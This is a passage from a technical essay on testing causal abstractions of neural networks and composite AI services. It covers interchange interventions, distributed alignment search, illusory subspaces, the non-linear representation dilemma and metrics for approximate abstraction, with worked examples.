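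where ε is a small positive number such as 0.1. If exactly one pair is equal, one distance is 0 and D is positive. If both pairs are equal, D is 0, and if neither is, D is negative. The answer is therefore "false" when D is positive and "true" otherwise. (The published decision rule has the two labels the wrong way round.)

The alignment matches Y₁ to the first block and Y₂ to the second. It merges all positive distances into the single value "unequal". This is harmless because changing a distance from 1 to 3, for example, never changes whether D is positive.

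Suppose the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). Each has exactly one equal pair, so the answer to both is "false". Copying the first block from the source makes both distances 1, and D falls to −1.8, so the network outputs "true". The algorithm also outputs "true", because both pairs now count as unequal. Copying the second block instead makes both distances 0, and the network and the algorithm again both output "true".

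With three objects there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. That gives 81² = 6,561 single-source swaps for each of the two variables, and 81³ = 531,441 swaps in which Y₁ and Y₂ come from two different sources. Geiger and colleagues checked them all by computer, and every one matched. According to the algorithm, the base no longer matters once both variables have new values, so running each pair of sources with all 81 bases also checks that nothing from the base reaches the output by another path.

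A network that learns the task from examples is harder to test. The two variables may be spread over all its neurons, so the experimenter first has to find coordinates that separate them.

### The same task as a system of services

Suppose three AI services do the task. The first judging service receives the first two objects and sends "equal" or "unequal". The second judging service does the same with the last two objects. A comparing service receives only these messages and answers "true" if they are the same. The algorithm above exactly describes this composite, with Y₁ and Y₂ as the two messages, so every swap matches and IIA is 1.

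An impostor can have three services and the same vocabulary of messages. Its first service works as before. Its second service receives all four objects, works out the final answer by itself, and sends "equal" for "true" and "unequal" for "false". The third service passes this answer on and ignores the first message. The impostor is right on all 81 inputs, so no test of its answers can distinguish it from the two-judge composite, but swaps can, as the earlier pair of inputs shows.

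| Run on the base (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) | Two-judge composite | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| no swap | false | false |
| first message copied from the source | true | false |
| second message copied from the source | true | false |
| both messages copied from the source | false | false |

To find the impostor's IIA, write e₁(b) for whether the first pair in input b is equal, and e₂(b) for whether the second pair is. Suppose we copy the second message from source s. The two-judge model combines the base's first pair with the source's second pair, so it predicts "true" when

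$$e_1(b) = e_2(s)$$

The impostor's second message already contains the complete answer for the source, so the impostor outputs "true" when

$$e_1(s) = e_2(s)$$

The right-hand sides are the same and each e has only two possible values. The two outputs therefore match exactly when e₁(b) = e₁(s), meaning that the first pairs of base and source are either both equal or both unequal. If all inputs are equally likely, a pair of objects is equal with probability 3/9 = 1/3 and unequal with probability 2/3. Since we draw the base and the source independently,

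$$\mathrm{IIA} = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

Counting gives the same result. The first pair is equal in 27 inputs and unequal in 54, so 27² + 54² = 3,645 of the 6,561 swaps match.

A score of 5/9 is poor here, wherever one sets the pass mark. A broken system that always answers "true" would get the same score, because the two-judge model predicts "true" after 5/9 of the swaps. On ordinary inputs, the broken system is right on only 45 of 81, while the impostor is right on all of them.

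Swapping the first message also gives 5/9, but for a different reason. The impostor's output doesn't depend on this message, so the swap never changes it. The output matches the two-judge model only when that model also predicts no change, so the score on the 2,916 impactful swaps is 0. Swapping the second message still gives 5/9 on impactful swaps. The second message does affect the output, though not in the way the two-judge model predicts.

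*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that IIA does not show how failures are distributed over the inputs. In the impostor, every swap within the group of 27 or within the group of 54 matches, and every swap between the groups fails. A tester who happened to use only inputs whose first two objects differ would give the impostor a perfect score.

The score rejects only the two-judge description of the impostor. A model in which the second message is the final answer would match the impostor on every swap. The impostor also has three services that an engineer could replace one at a time, but none of its messages carries the judgement about the second pair by itself.

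### Ablation and causal scrubbing

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system and check for damage. They may set the part's activations to zero, to their average or to random noise, or copy them from a random input. The corresponding high-level model needs only one internal variable, indicating whether the part is intact. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can show whether a system uses something but not how. If we fix the second message at "equal", the two-judge composite's accuracy drops from 100% to 33%, and the impostor's drops to 56%. The message therefore matters in both systems, but we can't tell from these two results that it means something different in each. Fixing the first message does distinguish them, because the impostor's accuracy stays at 100%.

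Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, is closer to the interchange intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes its operations as resampling that preserves behaviour. If the hypothesis assigns a meaning to part of the system, the experimenter replaces that part's state with its state on another input that has the same meaning. If the hypothesis treats a connection as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any input. If the hypothesis is correct, these replacements leave the output unchanged. In the two-judge composite, replacing an "equal" from the second judge with an "equal" from any other run would not change the answer. In the impostor, choosing a source whose second pair has the same status as the base's preserves the answer only 5/9 of the time, so causal scrubbing would detect the impostor too.

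Unlike an interchange intervention, causal scrubbing does not change values in the high-level model, so it does not test what that model predicts when a value changes. Suppose someone claims that in the two-judge composite both messages carry all four objects, and that the comparing service takes the second pair from the first message and the first pair from the second message, which is the reverse of what it does. Causal scrubbing cannot refute this claim, because the only input with the same four objects as the base is the base itself. An interchange intervention can. If the base has an equal first pair and an unequal second pair, and we copy in the second message from an input with two equal pairs, the claim predicts "false" but the composite outputs "true".

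### Which swaps to run

With 81 inputs, one can run every swap, but real services accept too many inputs for that, so the choice of swaps matters. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in networks that resemble the impostor. Each network receives three handwritten digits in different colours. The first digit determines which of the other two counts, and the network outputs whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In three of the networks, a separate component reads the first digit and makes the selection. These networks classify every held-out image correctly, but setting the unit that supposedly represents the first digit has no effect.

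Khanzadeh and colleagues chose efficiently among candidate descriptions by running only interventions on which the remaining candidates disagreed. All the candidates gave the same wrong account of what the first digit's unit did. When the procedure could set that unit and had its largest budget, 97% of runs on these networks ended with a false guarantee that the surviving descriptions were accurate. Twenty additional interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of the false guarantees. Choosing interventions at random from the beginning exposed the problem in 97% of runs, although elsewhere in the study this approach needed several times as many interventions. A tester comparing rival descriptions of a composite system should therefore include some random interventions, even where every description predicts the same result.

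## Learned alignments and what a match can prove

A tester who copies messages between services knows where each message is. In a trained network, nobody has labelled the places where an intermediate result might be, and the result may share its neurons with other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) met this problem in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They trained a small network on hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, until it answered perfectly. They then searched for two groups of neurons, one for each pair, that record whether the objects in that pair are equal. The best groups they found had an IIA of only 0.60, when guessing would give about 0.50.

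The network may never compute the two equalities, or it may compute them but spread them over neurons that the search treated as indivisible. Nothing in training favours one variable per neuron, since a later layer can use a weighted sum of a hundred neurons as easily as a single one. In the 1980s, Paul Smolensky and others described concepts in neural networks as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for such patterns.

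### Rotate, swap, rotate back

A circuit with two neurons shows how a poor choice of coordinates can hide a variable. It should output "true" only when both inputs are 1. Like the rotated circuit that illustrated bijective translation, it mixes the inputs by an angle of 20 degrees:

$$N_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad N_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The output is true if N₁ + N₂ is greater than 1.8. For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) the sums are 0, 1.28, 0.60 and 1.88, so the circuit is always right.

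Suppose a tester matches N₁ to the first input and N₂ to the second. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the source's first input into the base should give "true". But N₁ is 0.60 on the source and N₂ is 0.94 on the base, and their sum of 1.54 gives "false".

Rotating the pair of activations by −20 degrees undoes the mixing, so the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), and the circuit outputs "true". In the rotated coordinates, all 32 swaps match. Swapping single neurons matches in 30 of the 32 cases, so an alignment that is wrong about both neurons still scores 94%.

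In a real network the tester doesn't know the angle, and a layer has far more than two dimensions, so DAS learns the rotation R. If the layer's activations are $h_b$ on the base and $h_s$ on the source, the swap produces

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_b + P_1 R\,h_s\big)$$

P₁ keeps the rotated coordinates that the tester has set aside for the high-level variable and turns the rest into 0. P₀ does the opposite. Gradient descent then adjusts the angles θ of the rotation to reduce the loss

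$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{b,s}\log p_\theta\big(H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big|\,b, s\big)$$

H with its subscript is the high-level model's prediction, as in the formula for IIA. The term $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network assigns to this prediction after the swap. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the rotation changes. The tester still chooses the layer and the number of coordinates by hand.

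DAS in effect looks for the rotation that gives a hypothesis the highest score, so its scores are hard to interpret without scores for rival hypotheses. Geiger and colleagues also tested rival hypotheses. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer.

| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| computes both equalities, then compares them | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
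| computes only the first equality before the final step | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| stores the first object and leaves everything else to the final step | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The network seems to compute both equalities in its first layer, and by the third it has presumably combined them into the answer. Geiger and colleagues report the best of three training runs, scored on the same examples they used to train the rotation, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

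A mislabeled variable can also get a perfect score. In a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found coordinates that matched the relation between the two differing words, with an IIA of 1.00. A second rotation within those coordinates separated them into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network was storing the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. The same check on the equality network did not find the first object's identity in the coordinates for the first equality (IIA of 0.51).

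Later in 2023, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to a larger model, Alpaca, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Their version learns how many coordinates to swap. They asked Alpaca whether a price lay between two amounts and found two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), compared methods for locating variables, and DAS did best. However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that no rotation could locate one of the benchmark's proposed variables, the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition, in a Llama model that gets over 99% of the sums right.

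### Swaps that work through a dormant route

A learned direction can pass the test in a part of the network that contributes nothing to the behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen.

Suppose a network carries a yes-or-no fact r around one of its layers, with r = 1 for yes and r = −1 for no. The layer has two neurons, D and M. D always equals r, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use M, but M is 0 on every input. The network outputs "yes" if r + 2M is greater than 0. In ordinary runs the output therefore depends on r alone, and copying D, M or both from another run doesn't change the output.

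Now swap along the diagonal direction halfway between the two neurons, v = (1, 1)/√2. A swap along a single direction changes the base activations to

$$h' = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

If the base is a "no" run with (D, M) = (−1, 0) and the source is a "yes" run with (1, 0), the swap gives (0, 1). Then r + 2M = −1 + 2 = 1, and the output changes to "yes". A swap in the other direction gives M = −1 and changes "yes" to "no". Every swap matches the hypothesis that this layer stores the fact, so IIA is 100%. However, the swap takes the difference between the runs from D, which Makelov and colleagues call a causally disconnected direction, and changes the output through M, which they call dormant.

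Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the earlier task of supplying the name "Mary" at the end of a sentence about Mary and John. DAS located a direction that seemed to hold the positions of the names, in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. An MLP layer spreads its input over many neurons and then compresses their activations into a smaller output. Many activation patterns produce the same output, so disconnected directions are common there. The researchers expect to find an illusory direction in nearly every MLP layer that lies between two communicating components. They do not reject the method, because they also located a direction for name positions in the stream of activations between layers and confirmed with further experiments that the network used it.

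Wu, Geiger and others, including the developers of DAS, replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that nothing reads, as *Parasite Features* summarises it. When one layer writes a value along one direction and a later layer reads along a different one, part of what the first layer writes has no effect. An unread component therefore doesn't prove that there is an illusion.

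I find the reply sound, but it does not resolve the problem with the layer containing D and M. The component that has an effect there never varies in ordinary runs, which is suspicious. Swapping the whole layer exposes the problem, because the output stays the same. This result also fits a layer in which two signals carry the fact and always cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider that possibility but think it is unlikely in so many layers.

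The diagonal swap also leaves M at 1, a value that no input produces. Grant and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent representations. According to *Parasite Features*, they distinguish harmless cases, in which the swap only changes directions the network doesn't use, from pernicious ones, in which it activates pathways that ordinary inputs don't activate. Testers can compare the activations after a swap with those from ordinary runs, and a large difference is reason to distrust the match. A small difference is only mildly reassuring, because some false matches leave the network in states that other inputs do produce.

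### Recoding the impostor

More freedom in choosing coordinates allows worse mistakes. The impostor's first service judges the first pair, while its second works out the final answer alone. The impostor's IIA under the two-judge description was 5/9. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a circuit with the same structure, and its analysis shows how to raise the impostor's score to 1 without changing the impostor.

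Write the two messages as m₁ and m₂, with 1 for "equal" and −1 for "unequal", and define two new variables:

$$y_1 = m_1, \qquad y_2 = m_1 m_2$$

The second message is "equal" when both pairs have the same status, so y₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair is equal. The recoding loses no information, because m₂ = y₁y₂. If we copy y₂ from a source s into a base b and translate back, the second message becomes y₁(b)·y₂(s). This compares the base's first pair with the source's second pair, as the two-judge model predicts. Copying y₁ also gives the predicted result, so every swap matches the model.

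But y₂ belongs to neither service, just like the sum of two services' outputs in an earlier example. Geiger, Harding and Icard admit that many people would refuse to say that such a circuit works by two separate comparisons, and I would too.

### Any algorithm, any network

For the impostor, the recoding was simple and we could write it down. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, in principle, a suitable recoding exists for almost every network. They allow any alignment map that is invertible and works layer by layer. For any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that meets five assumptions, there is then a map under which every swap matches. The assumptions are:

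1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them, as with all finite texts or all images of a given size.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one pattern of activations that would make the network produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, with at least one left over in each layer.
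5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. For example, they prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second assumption, if one ignores rounding.

The 81 inputs of the hierarchical equality task illustrate the idea of the proof. If we number them from 1 to 81, we can choose a map that turns the activations of a two-neuron layer on input k into the pair (k, k). The first coordinate stands for the variable "the first pair is equal", whose value is determined by k. In ordinary runs, applying the map and then its inverse leaves the activations unchanged, so the network behaves as before.

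A swap from source s into base b gives the pair (s, b). Unless s and b are the same, no input produces this pair, so we are free to choose what the map does with it. There are 81 × 80 = 6,480 such pairs. For each, we work out the algorithm's answer and map the pair to an unused pattern of activations that makes the network give the same answer. The third assumption guarantees that such patterns exist, and there are infinitely many of them. The network then matches the algorithm on every swap. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, with more coordinates.

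The resulting map is a table of the algorithm's answers. It requires only that the network can produce each output from some pattern of activations, so the match provides no evidence about how the network computes. Sutter and colleagues call the construction an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem does not imply that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

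Sutter and colleagues' experiments are more worrying because the maps were learned. The experiments compared three kinds of map: no recoding, a rotation as in DAS, and a reversible neural network, which can transform activations in complicated, nonlinear ways.

In a trained hierarchical equality network, rotations gave the familiar result of high scores in the early layers and much lower ones in the third. With a reversible network as the map, scores were almost perfect in every layer. The finding that the network keeps the two equalities in its early layers therefore does not hold under a more flexible map. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80%.

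One algorithm, which stores the first object and leaves the rest to the final step, scored only about 50% with every map. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only implies that a suitable map exists. Further tests suggested that the activations contained the first object's identity, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small to use it.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order both times. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, but those with 31 and 70 million never do. The flexible maps nevertheless matched the algorithm to models of every size. The match was perfect on models with random weights. It was somewhat worse on the two small models after training, perhaps because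 their activations had bunched into a few directions.

The theorem does not cover these results, because networks that fail at the task violate its fifth assumption. Since an untrained model has no method for choosing the right name, the map must be supplying one. Geiger and colleagues ran a similar check on DAS in 2023. Using rotations, they could not raise the IIA of a small random network at all, but they could when its hidden layer was many times larger than its input. They concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That may be true of rotations in small networks, but plainly not of reversible networks in general.

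### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Many researchers believe that networks store information along directions in activation space, so a linear map should be enough to find it. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, scores for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while an eight-layer reversible map scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

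Networks may not store every variable linearly. Language models seem to represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as evidence of non-linear storage. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the circle as linear but in more than one dimension. They knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that do store information non-linearly. A tester who allows only linear maps would miss such variables.

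Linear maps can also appear to reveal mechanisms that a model doesn't have. *Parasite Features* begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The experiment adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but whose output connects to nothing. A map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying the combined coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the verb plural, as if the model followed a rule that women take plural verbs.

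Unlike M in the earlier example, the direction that has the effect is one the model uses, though for something else. The swap may leave the model in a state it reaches on other inputs, so a check for unusual activations could miss the problem. The paper proves that a suitable linear map always exists if one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a suitable rotation always exists too.

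The paper then reports such false matches in real models. It uses a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment of two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than DAS. With this map, the rule about women and plural verbs appeared to hold in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. An apparent "carry the one" variable also turned up in the Llama model, where rotations alone had failed. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, for example, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

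Several observations suggest that the carry variable is spurious. The direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one is perpendicular to the direction that changes the answer, whereas the corresponding directions are not perpendicular for subject-verb agreement, which the Pythia model really performs. Removing both coordinates from the Llama model reduces its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though other parts of the model may compensate. A similar map can also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which would be odd if the match had revealed how the model adds. However, the definition of a parasite feature depends on two directions being "causally independent", which the paper defines only informally, so borderline cases will be hard to settle.

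### Charging for complexity and demanding generalisation

One could penalise flexible alignment maps for their complexity instead of banning them. Researchers had the same debate earlier about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. They proposed limiting what a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how short a description of the data it allows. None of these proposals settled how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled answer for alignment maps either.

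An easier safeguard is to train the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights. If the trained network scores 98% and the random copy scores 97%, the map accounts for most of the score. If the copy scores 55%, the result is harder to dismiss. This test doesn't require deciding how much to penalize complexity, but it would not catch every parasite feature, because parasite features depend on directions that training creates.

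Geiger, Harding and Icard instead place the theorem in an old philosophical dispute. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if implementing a program only requires some mapping between its states and an object's, then almost any object implements almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that the theorem matches to it, because the map lets an experimenter fully control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match is explanatory, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases that weren't used to find the match.

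Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we think she does it by judging each pair and comparing the judgements. If she also understands arrows, she should be able to compare pairs of arrows. Similarly, a model that really checks a price against two limits should also be able to check prices in Turkish lira. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on altered versions of a task.

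Sutter and colleagues have evidence that this requirement can make the test harder to pass. The flexible map's IIA was low when the sentences used to train it shared no names with those used to test it. But the perfect scores on random Pythia models also came from held-out sentences, which were of the same kind as the training sentences, and the false carry variable worked on held-out sums too. Setting aside a random tenth of the data is therefore not enough. The test inputs should also differ from the training inputs in some way that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, such as using new names or a new currency.

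### Recodings that keep the blocks intact

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger work out exactly which changes of coordinates are harmless. The paper concerns methods that learn to divide a representation into blocks, such as one block per object in an image. These methods can often guarantee that they have found the right blocks, but not that the individual coordinates within a block mean anything. Two training runs may therefore describe the same block in different coordinates, which raises the question of whether a causal claim about the blocks that is true in one run is still true in the other.

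It would if the recoding T has the form

$$T = \sigma \circ \mathrm{Diag}\big(D^{(1)}, \ldots, D^{(B)}\big)$$

Each D invertibly recodes one block without using the other blocks, and σ then rearranges the coordinates without combining them. Recodings of this form preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks, provided that the tester tracks where σ moves each block's coordinates. Any other invertible recoding breaks at least one of these abstractions.

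Their example of a harmful recoding has two variables that are each 0 or 1. The recoding keeps the second variable and replaces the first with a bit that is 1 only when the two differ. In the new coordinates, "set the first variable to 0" becomes "copy the second coordinate into the first", which is no longer a hard intervention on one block. The recoding that rescued the impostor has the same flaw, since it multiplies one service's message by the other's. Mixing blocks is sometimes harmless. If a high-level variable depends only on whether two bits differ, flipping both according to a third bit from another block leaves the variable unchanged.

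Zaghw and colleagues also tried moving interventions between separately trained models. They trained a reference model and ten others on artificial data with two known blocks, then kept only the four of the ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They edited one block in the reference model and translated the edit, block by block, into those four. The results were close to correct, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction without any edit. The setting was favourable because the models' architecture matched the way the data had been generated. The theorem assumes that someone already has the right blocks and an exact abstraction, so it doesn't help find them.

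### Boundaries fixed before the test

In a composite system, engineers have usually fixed the blocks before anyone runs a swap. The planner's message is one block and the search tool's passages are another. If a tester copies a whole block, it makes no difference which map φ they use within it:

$$\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_s)\big) = h_s$$

The map and its inverse cancel, so the receiving service gets exactly what the sending service produced on the source request. The swap therefore can't activate a dormant direction separately from the rest of the message, and the map can't supply a hidden table of answers. Any recoding that treats each of the impostor's messages separately leaves its IIA at 5/9. A tester can raise the score only by mixing the two messages, which removes the boundary the test was supposed to examine.

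Whole-message swaps can still create unusual situations. If the request is about Oslo and the copied plan is about Lisbon, a writing service may stop to point out the mismatch, which it would rarely do in normal use. This is less likely when the source request differs from the base request in only one respect. A successful swap shows that the engineers' boundaries fit, but other ways of dividing the system may fit as well.

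Finding services inside one network is much harder. Suppose a single language model plans and criticises in the same run, and a researcher trains a flexible map that finds a "planner" variable and a "critic" variable with an IIA of 98%. Untrained Pythia models reached comparable scores on a task they couldn't do, so this result is not evidence that the model contains two services. The same score from a linear map would be somewhat better evidence, especially if it fell sharply on a copy with random weights, held up on new kinds of request, and came from coordinates whose removal damaged the model's work. Even then, the researcher would have found two variables inside a model but wouldn't know whether anyone could replace the planner without changing the critic.

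The two cases differ in when someone draws the boundary. If engineers declare in advance that a certain message carries the plan, a single swap can show that they are wrong. Searching through millions of possible boundaries for one that passes makes such a failure unlikely. Composite systems lose some of the advantage of a boundary fixed in advance when their models exchange latent messages, which consist of activations instead of text, because a tester may then learn a map inside the message and swap only part of it.

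## What a partial score means

A single failed intervention refutes a constructive abstraction, and real systems seldom meet so strict a standard. If a writing service follows the passages it receives on 99 requests and misreads them on the hundredth, an engineer would still want to call the abstraction roughly right. To measure how closely it fits, a tester has to make several decisions that the theory leaves open.

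### Three choices behind a score

Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction with a single expression:

$$\mathbb{S}_{I\sim\mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(M^{*}_{\omega(I)})\big)\Big]$$

The brackets contain the two sides of the consistency equation, and Sim measures how close they are. The distribution ℙ determines how often each intervention I comes up. The statistic 𝕊 combines the comparisons into one number, for instance by averaging them. IIA is the version in which Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and 𝕊 is the average.

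Their example compares a model that adds any two whole numbers with a simpler one that handles only multiples of ten. The translation from the detailed model to the simple one rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25, the detailed model gives 37, which rounds down to 30, and the simple model gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simple model still gives 30. The simple model is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. That happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5.

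The verdict on these two models changes as soon as we change any of the three choices.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| average error, all last digits equally likely | 4.5 |
| largest error instead of the average | 10 |
| share of exact matches | 55% |
| share of answers within 10 of each other | 100% |
| average error if all numbers end in 0 | 0 |
| average error if all numbers end in 9 | 10 |

Someone adding up a national budget could ignore the error, but a shop whose prices all end in 9 would get the total wrong for every pair of items.

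In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern start from the largest error. Their simple model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if

$$\max_{I}\ d\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(M^{*}_{\omega(I)})\big)\le\alpha$$

where d is a distance and the maximum covers every allowed intervention under all external conditions. This is a guarantee, which an average can't provide. But a sample of swaps can't establish it, because the worst case may be one that the tester didn't run. It is also useless when outputs can only agree or disagree, since a description that fails once in a million swaps then has the same worst case as one that always fails.

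Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern therefore add softer versions. One averages over external conditions but still takes the worst intervention, and another measures the probability of an error of at least a given size. They also let the tester weight the different ways of carrying out an intervention. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heater to reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Similarly, many texts could express the same plan in a composite system, and a few might contain a phrase that the writing service wrongly treats as an instruction. A tester can give those texts little weight if the concern is accidents, but not if it is attackers.

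Even scores on the same scale may measure different things. Asiaee separates fidelity, which is based on how far two models' outputs disagree, from recovery, which is common in activation patching. To measure recovery, an experimenter copies part of the state from a run on a clean input into a run on a corrupted one and computes

$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

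where g is some measure of the behaviour. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. A recovery of 0.7 means that the copied state closed 70% of the gap, whether or not anyone had a theory of what it contained. Because of the clipping, a patch that makes the behaviour worse gets the same score as one that does nothing.

A good result can also come from a check that had nothing to test. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) tests several metrics on abstractions known to be correct. One check disturbs low-level variables that the high-level model doesn't account for. Most of the benchmark's systems have no such variables, and the paper calls the check vacuous for those systems.

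The theory also has no pass mark. Geiger and colleagues call a model an η-approximate abstraction if its score exceeds a cutoff η, but they give η no value. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern don't fix α either, and they leave the distance open because it is "application-dependent". A tester can decide that 95% is enough for a shopping assistant, but that judgement about the application isn't evidence about mechanisms.

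### Different systems with the same score

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) raises the question of whether a description that matches 70% of swaps is mostly right or could be completely misleading. Three imaginary systems show why the score isn't enough to decide.

- The description is right for 84% of requests, and a swap fails whenever the base or the source is one of the others. The score is 0.84², or about 70%.
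- The requests fall into two kinds, making up 82% and 18% of the total. Every swap within a kind matches and every swap between kinds fails. The score is 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%.
- The message has no effect at all, but the high-level model predicts a change in only 30% of swaps. The score is again 70%.

An engineer should add a warning about scope to the first description, add the missing variable to the second, and discard the third.

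Low scores need the same care, because a swap can have an effect without having the predicted one. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) studied why models that report a spatial fact correctly often fail to use it in later steps. In one experiment, they looked for an intermediate result inside Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, as it solved arithmetic problems in plain text. In one base problem, a register starts at 10, is set to 2, and then has 3 added, so the answer is 5. In the source problem, the register also starts at 10, but the first action adds 2, making 12, and the second removes 1, leaving 11. If a swap moves the 12 into the base problem, the model should answer 12 + 3 = 15.

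Zhang and Lu tried 16 such pairs at eight layers and three positions in the text, for a total of 384 swaps. None produced the predicted answer, although 13 changed the model's answer. The probability of the original correct answer fell by about 5% on average, while the probability of the predicted answer showed no clear change. Control swaps at an unrelated position changed none of 128 answers, so the 13 changes were probably not a software artefact.

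Someone who only checked whether swaps changed the output could have reported 13 successes. But the swaps didn't make the model less accurate overall. Without swaps, it got 14 of the 16 problems right, equivalent to 336 correct answers in 384 runs, and it gave the same number of correct answers after the swaps. Either the swaps corrected as many answers as they made wrong, or they only changed answers to problems the model was already getting wrong.

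*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, rightly says that a swap should produce the predicted computation and not merely degrade the model. It also warns that copying a whole internal state may transfer several things at once, such as the content and how far the computation has progressed.

The null result is also narrow. Each swap replaced the state at only one position in the text, and the 384 swaps reused the same 16 pairs. The model may spread the intermediate value over several positions, or it may recompute the value from the instructions, which were still available. Zhang and Lu limit their conclusion to the single-position mapping they tested.

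### Several models for one network

A partial score may mean that a network works in different ways on different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-2 after training it to add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. They compared seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable that holds either one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

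DAS could locate each of the three numbers separately in the first four of the network's 12 layers, but only their total by layer 11. In the layers between, the models with a single number or a partial sum matched some swaps but not all. X + Y did better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y.

The model with the total scored 100% in every layer, even those where the network hadn't added anything yet. If a swap copies all the relevant information about the source input, the network will output the source's total, whatever form that information takes. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial because it fits perfectly without explaining anything. The one-mechanism description of a composite system is trivial in the same way.

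For the middle layers, they built combined models that switch between simple ones depending on the input. For example, a combined model could add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when X is larger. They call the share of inputs with a nontrivial model the *strength* of the hypothesis, and they measure its faithfulness by IIA. Strength and faithfulness trade off. Giving every input the trivial model makes the hypothesis perfectly faithful but reduces its strength to zero.

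To divide up the inputs, the researchers ran swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs. For each simple model, they collected as many inputs as they could while keeping the IIA within that group at a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest group to its model and repeated the process with the remaining inputs. In layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single models at thresholds of 90% and above.

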